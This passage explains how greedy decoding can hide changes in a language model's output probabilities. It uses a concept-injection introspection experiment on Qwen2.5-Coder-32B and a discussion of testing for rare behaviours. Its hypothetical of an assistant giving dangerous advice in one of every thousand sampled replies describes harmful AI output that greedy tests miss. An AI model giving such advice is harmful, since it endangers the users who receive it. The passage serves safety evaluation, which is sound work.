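Greedy output can also stay the same when the model's distribution changes a lot. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (vgel.me) describes a version of the injected-thought test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Vogel injected a concept during the first exchange, removed it, and then asked whether the model had detected an injected thought. The reply began with "The answer is", and Vogel measured the probability that the next token would be "yes". A longer version of the prompt also explained how a model might be able to access its earlier states.

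| Concept and prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Greedy answer after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, short prompt | 0.15% | 0.52% | No |
| Bread, short prompt | 0.15% | 0.19% | No |
| Cat, with explanation | 0.76% | 53.1% | Yes |
| Bread, with explanation | 0.76% | 20.2% | No |

With the longer prompt, injecting "bread" made "yes" about 27 times as likely, but the greedy answer was still "no". Injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" to just over one half, which changed the greedy answer to "yes". The probabilities show that the injection had a substantial effect in both cases.

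To check whether injections simply make "yes" more likely, vgel.me also used unrelated questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The probability of "yes" stayed at or below 0.005 percent.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern with more concepts. Averaged over nine concepts, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent with the short prompt and from 0.8 to 39.9 percent with the explanation. After an injection, the logit lens showed "yes" close to 100 percent around layer 60 of 64, but the last few layers lowered it again. As with the seahorse, the top-ranked token differed from the one that seemed most likely in earlier layers, though Vogel warns that the logit lens can mislead.

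The shift may not mean that the model detects the injection. On questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections moved the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points, so part of the effect may come from general uncertainty. The explanation also did not help every model; in Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. Even so, the distribution changed while the greedy answer stayed the same.

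With sampling, a researcher would need about 1,900 samples per condition to tell 0.15 percent from 0.52 percent, if the expected difference must be twice its standard error. Reading the probability directly takes one run of the network per condition. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues estimate that this is more efficient by several orders of magnitude.

### Rare behaviours

Greedy decoding hides unlikely outputs, which matter most when a model serves many people. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 sampled replies to a common question, because the token that starts the advice has a probability of 0.001. A tester using greedy decoding would never see the advice, however often they repeated the question, but a million sampled replies would contain it about 1,000 times.

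An average rate of 1 in 1,000 could also mean that the assistant gives the advice every time, but only for 1 prompt in 1,000. Greedy decoding would then reveal the advice whenever a tester tried one of those prompts. Finding no problems in greedy tests is therefore evidence against behaviour that certain prompts reliably trigger, provided the tests include such prompts, but it is almost no evidence against behaviour that has a low probability on every prompt.

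Ordinary sampling also needs many replies to detect a rare behaviour. If the behaviour appears in 1 in 1,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies misses it 37 percent of the time, and a test of 3,000 misses it about 5 percent of the time. Developers who can read token probabilities can take a reply that would count as the behaviour and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the probability of that reply. If the first token of the dangerous advice has a probability of 0.01 and the rest of the sentence 0.1, that sentence has a probability of 0.001. The rate of the behaviour is at least that high, since the model could give the same advice in many other wordings.

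Forecasts of rare behaviour extend this idea to many prompts. A developer computes the probability of the behaviour for each prompt in a test set and tracks how the highest probability grows as the set gets larger. Suppose the highest is 1 in 100,000 among 100 prompts, 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts and 1 in 1,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, a million prompts would include one on which the model misbehaves about one time in ten. The forecast's accuracy depends on the trend continuing and on real users' prompts resembling the test prompts. But a greedy test of the same 10,000 prompts could easily record no cases, which would leave the developer with no trend to extend.
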